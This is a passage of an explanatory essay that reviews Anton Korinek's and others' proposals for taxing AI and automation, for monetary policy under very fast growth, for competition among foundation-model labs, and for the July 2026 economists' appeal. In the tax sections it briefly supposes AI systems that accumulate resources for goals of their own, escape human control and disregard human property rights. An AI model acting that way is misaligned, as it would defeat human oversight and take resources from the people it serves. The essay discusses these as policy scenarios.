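Korinek himself has argued for taxing robots early, to steer innovation rather than to raise revenue. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments can direct innovation toward tools that raise the demand for workers. AI that helps a nurse practitioner treat more illnesses makes her work more valuable, while a robot that does her job has the opposite effect. A firm choosing between the two has no reason to consider how its choice affects wages elsewhere.

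A tax on labor-replacing technology can do more good by supporting wages than harm by reducing output, because redistribution is costly. If redistribution cost nothing, the government could let firms pick the most productive technology and compensate the people who lose out. The case for the tax is therefore stronger where the safety net works badly.

The benefits of steering grow at first as technology devalues labor. Past a threshold they decline, because preserving demand for work that is worth very little does little for workers. The best policy then relies more on redistribution, and innovation policy shifts toward things that improve people's lives directly, such as cheaper consumer goods.

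The tax is also temporary in other models. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), found that the best robot tax falls to zero once today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, have retired. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), found that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once manual work becomes attractive to cognitive workers.

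*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits does not change how much a firm automates, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. A tax on pure profits is therefore good for raising revenue but useless for influencing how much firms automate. A charge on each robot or automated task does change that decision.

South Korea provides some evidence that firms respond to tax incentives. In 2018 it cut its tax credit for automation from 7% to 3% for large firms, and the affected industries installed fewer robots, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). ITIF, a think tank that favors automation, sees this as a warning. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, but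 also cites doubts that anyone can define a robot well enough to tax it. Steering is supposed to turn inventors toward tools that help workers, and the drop in installations doesn't show that this happened.

Korinek's two lines of work conflict on what governments should do in the next few years. The *Primer* lists steering among the preparations for Stage 1, but *The future of tax policy* leaves it out and compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Whether to steer depends on how well a country can compensate its workers and on timing. Redirecting research takes years, so it would have little time to take effect if machines could soon do most work.

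### Harvesting the AI economy

In Stage 2, consumption taxes fail because people no longer consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood suggest this could happen if, for example, a few owners have all they want and reinvest the rest, or if AI systems accumulate resources for goals of their own.

In their model, an AI entity owns all capital, K. Over a year this becomes AK, which includes the capital itself as well as what it has produced. The entity spends a fraction 1 − γ on its own goals. The government taxes the remaining γAK at rate τ and gives the money to people, who consume it:

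consumption = τγAK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)γAK

A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. After t years, their consumption is proportional to τ(1 − τ)ᵗ. Korinek and Lockwood measure well-being by the logarithm of consumption and multiply it by β for each year of delay. Leaving out everything that does not depend on the tax rate, the total is

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

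This is highest when τ = 1 − β. If people value next year's well-being at 96% of this year's (β = 0.96), the tax is 4% a year. The rate doesn't depend on how productive or patient the AI is.

The 4% tax applies to the capital stock plus its return, after the AI's own spending, so it is closer to a wealth tax than to a profit tax. If $100 of capital becomes $120, the tax is $4.80, or 24% of the $20 gain. If it becomes $103, the tax is $4.12, more than the $3 gain. Today's corporate tax would miss much of this base because it allows deductions for investment, so an AI company that reinvests its surplus may report very little profit.

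The 4% also depends on the logarithm. With a general elasticity σ, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, the formula is

τ = 1 − β^σ (γA)^(σ − 1)

With σ at 0.5, the rate is about 11% if capital grows 20% a year before tax, and 20% if it grows 50%. The rate rises with growth because people who expect to be much richer later want to consume more now. Korinek and Lockwood consider values of σ below 1 the most realistic, so 4% is better read as a low estimate.

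Weinzierl asks why an AI that humans no longer control would "allow" anyone to tax it. The question falls outside the model, which assumes the government can set the rate and collect the money. Growiec and colleagues likewise concede that redistribution policy becomes irrelevant if AI disregards human property rights. The harvesting tax is therefore useful only where people keep control, for example over an AI industry with a few very rich owners, and governments would need to establish it while they still have the power to tax AI.

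### Should capital taxes rise sooner?

If humans are still in charge, Weinzierl sees little reason to hesitate about taxing capital, because slower investment would be a minor loss amid abundance. He also thinks capital taxes help keep the system legitimate, a benefit that standard theory leaves out. Most countries tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the theory, and he expects support for these taxes to grow once AI has made its owners enormously rich.

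Weinzierl's argument also weakens the case for relying on consumption taxes in Stage 1. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax for now, and voters may not care that, in theory, the tax is only deferred. Weinzierl does not estimate how much legitimacy is worth, so governments cannot use his argument to set a tax rate.

Growiec and colleagues prefer capital or compute taxes, or universal basic capital, because these reduce inequality more than a consumption tax does. Capital and compute taxes would fall on the most concentrated income, whereas a consumption tax also falls on spending from wages and transfers. They expect token taxes to matter less as AI software becomes abundant and hardware earns most of the income. But they treat saving as a fixed share of income and do not calculate how much investment a capital tax would discourage, the effect that determines Korinek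 and Lockwood's ranking.

Dynan and colleagues list several options without choosing between them, including higher rates within the existing system, a wealth tax, and a VAT that exempts moderate amounts of consumption. They warn that capital can move abroad unless countries coordinate. A consumption tax has one advantage if governments act late, because it can still reach AI fortunes that their owners have not yet spent.

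They also warn that if governments wait for certainty, the owners of capital may become powerful enough to block reform. One remedy they suggest is to legislate automatic triggers now, such as public purchases of company shares that begin when capital's share of income passes a set level. Korinek and Lockwood name no such threshold for moving from one stage to the next. A trigger could provide one, but people who saw a consumption tax increase coming would still have a reason to buy early.

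## How should governments prepare for very fast growth?

Legislatures can take years to change a tax, while central banks adjust interest rates every few weeks. But central banks rely heavily on the unemployment rate to set interest rates, and Korinek warned in his 2024 paper that AI may make this signal useless. He spent only a few paragraphs on monetary and fiscal policy, mostly describing problems rather than policy tools for addressing them.

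### Monetary policy when jobs stop signaling inflation

The Phillips curve relates unemployment to inflation. When few people are out of work, firms must raise pay to attract staff, and they pass the cost on in their prices. A simple version is

inflation = expected inflation − κ(u − u*)

where u is the unemployment rate, u* is the rate at which inflation matches expectations, and κ is the strength of the effect.

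Suppose expected inflation is 2%, κ is 0.2 and u* is 4%. In the extreme 2030 scenario, unemployment is 11.9%, so the equation predicts inflation of only 0.4%, and a central bank would cut interest rates to revive the economy. But that economy is already growing by 15% a year, and shortages of chips or electricity could be pushing prices up. Cheaper loans would make the shortages worse, and accountants who had lost their jobs would not get them back.

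A defender of the Phillips curve could reply that u* has risen to around 12%, and that may be true. But central banks can only estimate u* from past inflation, and their estimates would lag if AI moved it by several points in a few years. Wages would also matter less for prices as labor became a smaller part of firms' costs.

Korinek suggests instead measuring how intensively firms use their capital, including computers and robots. The Federal Reserve already publishes such a figure for factories, mines and utilities, and extending it to data centers would be a practical first step. But machines can run day and night, so their owners may use them almost constantly in slumps as well as booms. The price of renting computing time might then be a better sign of shortages.

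He adds that the central bank's objective may need redefining, but he does not propose a new one. The Federal Reserve's legal goals include maximum employment and stable prices. Stable prices would still be useful after AGI, but maximum employment would be an odd goal if most people could no longer earn a living from work.

Governments would also need to rethink interest rates. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, capital earns 40% a year after depreciation (50% minus 10%). If people could borrow at close to today's rates, they would rush to buy machines and drive up prices.

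### Who would buy what the machines make?

Korinek thinks spending on investment goods could replace consumer spending in an automated economy. This would answer the common worry that such an economy would collapse because people without wages could not buy its products. Owners of AI could spend their income on chips, power plants and robots made by other automated firms. If households' purchases fell from $67 to $30 of every $100 produced, the economy could still sell everything as long as investment and government purchases rose from $33 to $70.

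Korinek still wants people to have incomes, because otherwise they would not share in the growth. This is a stronger reason to pay benefits than supporting demand, because a government that paid them only for that purpose could stop whenever investment boomed.

His argument works better for the long run than for the transition. People who lose their jobs cut their spending at once, but a power plant takes years to build. The economy could slump in between, and the right response would be lower interest rates and larger benefits. But unemployment would also be high in a boom with shortages, which calls for the opposite policies, so high unemployment alone would not show governments which response is needed.

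### Plans instead of a forecast

Korinek's main advice to policymakers in the interview with Sablik was scenario planning. A government would pick several possible paths for AI, test how different policies would perform on each, and prepare a plan for each. Suppose officials see an 80% chance of 4.5% unemployment and a 20% chance of 12%. A benefit system built for the average, 6%, would be too big for the more likely case and half the size needed for the other.

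To see which path the economy is on, Korinek would track four kinds of indicator:

- research breakthroughs, especially AI that automates AI research
- product releases, through benchmark scores and first-hand use
- deployment of AI across different sectors
- financial markets, including investment in AI, share prices and interest rates

Breakthroughs and benchmark gains come early, but they only show what AI can do. Firms' use of AI is much more closely tied to jobs and wages, but by the time it jumps, a government may have little time left to prepare.

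If investors expect faster growth, interest rates should rise substantially before that growth arrives. In the standard growth model that Korinek and Suh use, the real interest rate is ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. They set η to 2, so a rise of three percentage points in expected growth would raise the real interest rate by six percentage points. But heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, and Korinek notes that financial markets are prone to booms and busts.

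Korinek does not specify how far any indicator should move before a government changes plans, which leaves officials to make the hardest decision in the middle of a crisis. The automatic triggers that Dynan and colleagues suggest would let governments make some of these decisions in advance. Korinek also calls for flexible policy frameworks that respond quickly to sudden shifts, but he does not give a rule in the 2024 paper. His closest example is the older proposal to tie a basic income to non-labor income, so that payments would adjust without a new law.

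Korinek recommends closer collaboration between economic policymakers and AI developers so that officials can anticipate disruption. He does not propose that governments hire their own AI specialists, though they would probably need them to avoid depending for information on companies they may have to tax and regulate. The Federal Reserve has taken a first step by naming Charles Jones, Korinek's co-author on the 2026 model, to a working group on AI's effects, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *诺奖得主等200多位专家发声明* (2026).

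### Keeping AI markets competitive

Korinek's proposals are much more concrete on competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), he and Jai Vipra of Cornell University studied the market for foundation models, the large AI models that companies adapt to many uses. They attribute the pressure toward concentration mainly to costs. Training a model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. It can also sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers.

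Spending on computing power for leading models has roughly tripled each year. Suppose customers' payments leave $10 billion a year to cover training. If a leading model costs $1 billion a year to train, ten companies can break even. After two years of tripling, it costs $9 billion, and only one company can break even unless the market has grown too. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

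Talent and data add to the leaders' advantage. Researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful. By 2024, 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software, which made it harder for newcomers to gather training text. Large technology companies can also favor the AI labs they own or fund. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. But such ties can lower prices, because a combined company adds one profit margin instead of two.

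The most worrying pressure is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner and extends its lead. When they wrote, AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. The lead would keep growing only if the leader's loop ran faster than its rivals' and further progress did not become harder too quickly.

So far, competition has been stronger than Korinek and Vipra first feared. In their September 2023 draft, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one in only about 58% of comparisons. Sales were more concentrated. OpenAI's and Microsoft's products had 69% of the market at the end of 2023, and Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips by one estimate.

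A high market share alone doesn't prove that a company can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms may have won more customers. Regulators have to judge each market separately.

Korinek and Vipra match their remedies to the causes:

| Pressure toward concentration | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Leaders collect more data from users | Public training datasets, mandatory data sharing, limits on sharing data within a corporate group |
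| Users rarely switch | Common technical standards, services that offer several models for one fee |
| Good models help build better ones | Mandatory sharing of research results, quick outside access to the best tools |
| Big technology companies buy AI labs or tie them to exclusive deals | Stronger powers to stop mergers in advance, scrutiny of investments and cloud contracts |
| The whole economy comes to depend on a few models | Equal prices and terms for similar customers, as with electricity |

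They would also apply the same liability and licensing rules to AI services as to human professionals. Some US hospitals penalize nurses who override an algorithm that turns out to be right, so nurses may follow it even when they believe it is wrong. Neutral liability rules would remove this pressure.

A legislature could enact any of these measures, but some conflict with other goals. Mandatory data sharing clashes with privacy law. Publishing research and releasing models openly help new competitors but could also give anyone access to dangerous capabilities. Competition may also tempt labs to cut corners on safety. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may eventually have to sacrifice some competition for safety, but they do not specify when they should.

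Timing is another weakness. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before the strictest duties apply, and the AI market can change completely in that time. Taxing monopoly profits later would recover money for the public but leave the owners in control of a technology everyone else depended on.

### Politics, education and global governance

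Korinek fears that mass job displacement could cause unrest and help authoritarian movements, and that the owners of AI could gain enough power to undermine democracy. He urges governments to strengthen democratic institutions but does not explain how. His practical answer to instability is therefore the income support he proposes in other papers.

Korinek's one concrete proposal for education is to teach people at every level to use AI well, though he concedes that these skills would need constant updating. He told Sablik that he and another father would teach an AI course at their children's primary school. He also warned that schools may be training the equivalent of hand weavers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that existing skills could become a "legacy asset". He wants his own children to grow up as happy people and good citizens first and good workers second, but he has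 not turned that priority into a curriculum.

Internationally, he calls for common development standards, specialized institutions, ways to verify compliance and joint safety research. He lists what a treaty might cover but says little about how it would work. The economic reasoning is that safe AI would benefit everyone while only a few countries and companies paid for it, so they would spend too little. Korinek cited to Sablik an estimate by Jones that efforts to reduce existential risk from AI deserve more than 1% of GDP a year, which is roughly $300 billion for the US.

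Korinek asks who should own what AI invents and how long intellectual property protection should last, but leaves both questions open. He also warns that very fast growth could multiply energy use and emissions, though AI might speed up clean technologies such as nuclear fusion.

### What if institutions set the pace?

Much of this agenda is urgent only if the economy can change very quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. But even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years. They propose studying and reforming such bottlenecks, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

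Korinek also expects delays and lists barriers to automation. He thinks competition will weaken these barriers, sooner for consultants and car workers than for government employees. This is plausible where a faster firm can take its rivals' customers, but less convincing in medicine or law, where being faster does not exempt a firm from licensing rules. Some sectors could then grow rapidly while others held back total growth, and Korinek's more extreme scenarios would happen late or only in part.

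Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. The team plans to repeat these tests regularly with improved models. Governments that follow Korinek's indicators should therefore track AI's performance on messy, open-ended work as well as on standard benchmarks.

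Several of Korinek's proposals make sense even if Kapoor and colleagues are right. Scenario plans and better data on AI use cost little, and deployment data would be especially valuable if adoption sets the pace of growth. Teaching people to use AI would help slow organizations adapt. Stronger merger control is also worthwhile, because a few companies can dominate even a slow-growing market, and undoing a merger is harder than preventing it.

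Other steps can wait. A central bank should keep its employment goal as long as unemployment helps to predict inflation. Forcing labs to share research makes most sense if one lab is pulling ahead, and doing it too early could discourage investment. Kapoor and colleagues would add resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the harm when AI fails or someone misuses it. Korinek's plans give this little attention.

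### The July 2026 appeal

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers issued a public call to prepare. Korinek organized it with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He appears to have signed it too, since Buie-Moltz describes one of his colleagues as "also among the initial signatories". Korinek had joined Anthropic four months earlier.

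ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) noted that the appeal is four sentences long. It warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and calls on leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people. It names no specific policy, such as a tax or benefit.

The organizers counted 16 Nobel laureates among the first signatories, while Reuters counted 15 in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). Within two days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories include Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson on the right, and senior figures at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

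Such a broad list of signatories is good evidence that many economists now take very large effects from AI seriously, but weak evidence for Korinek's particular policies, because people who disagree about those policies could all sign. Acemoglu signed despite his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and used the occasion to call for redirecting AI to help workers.
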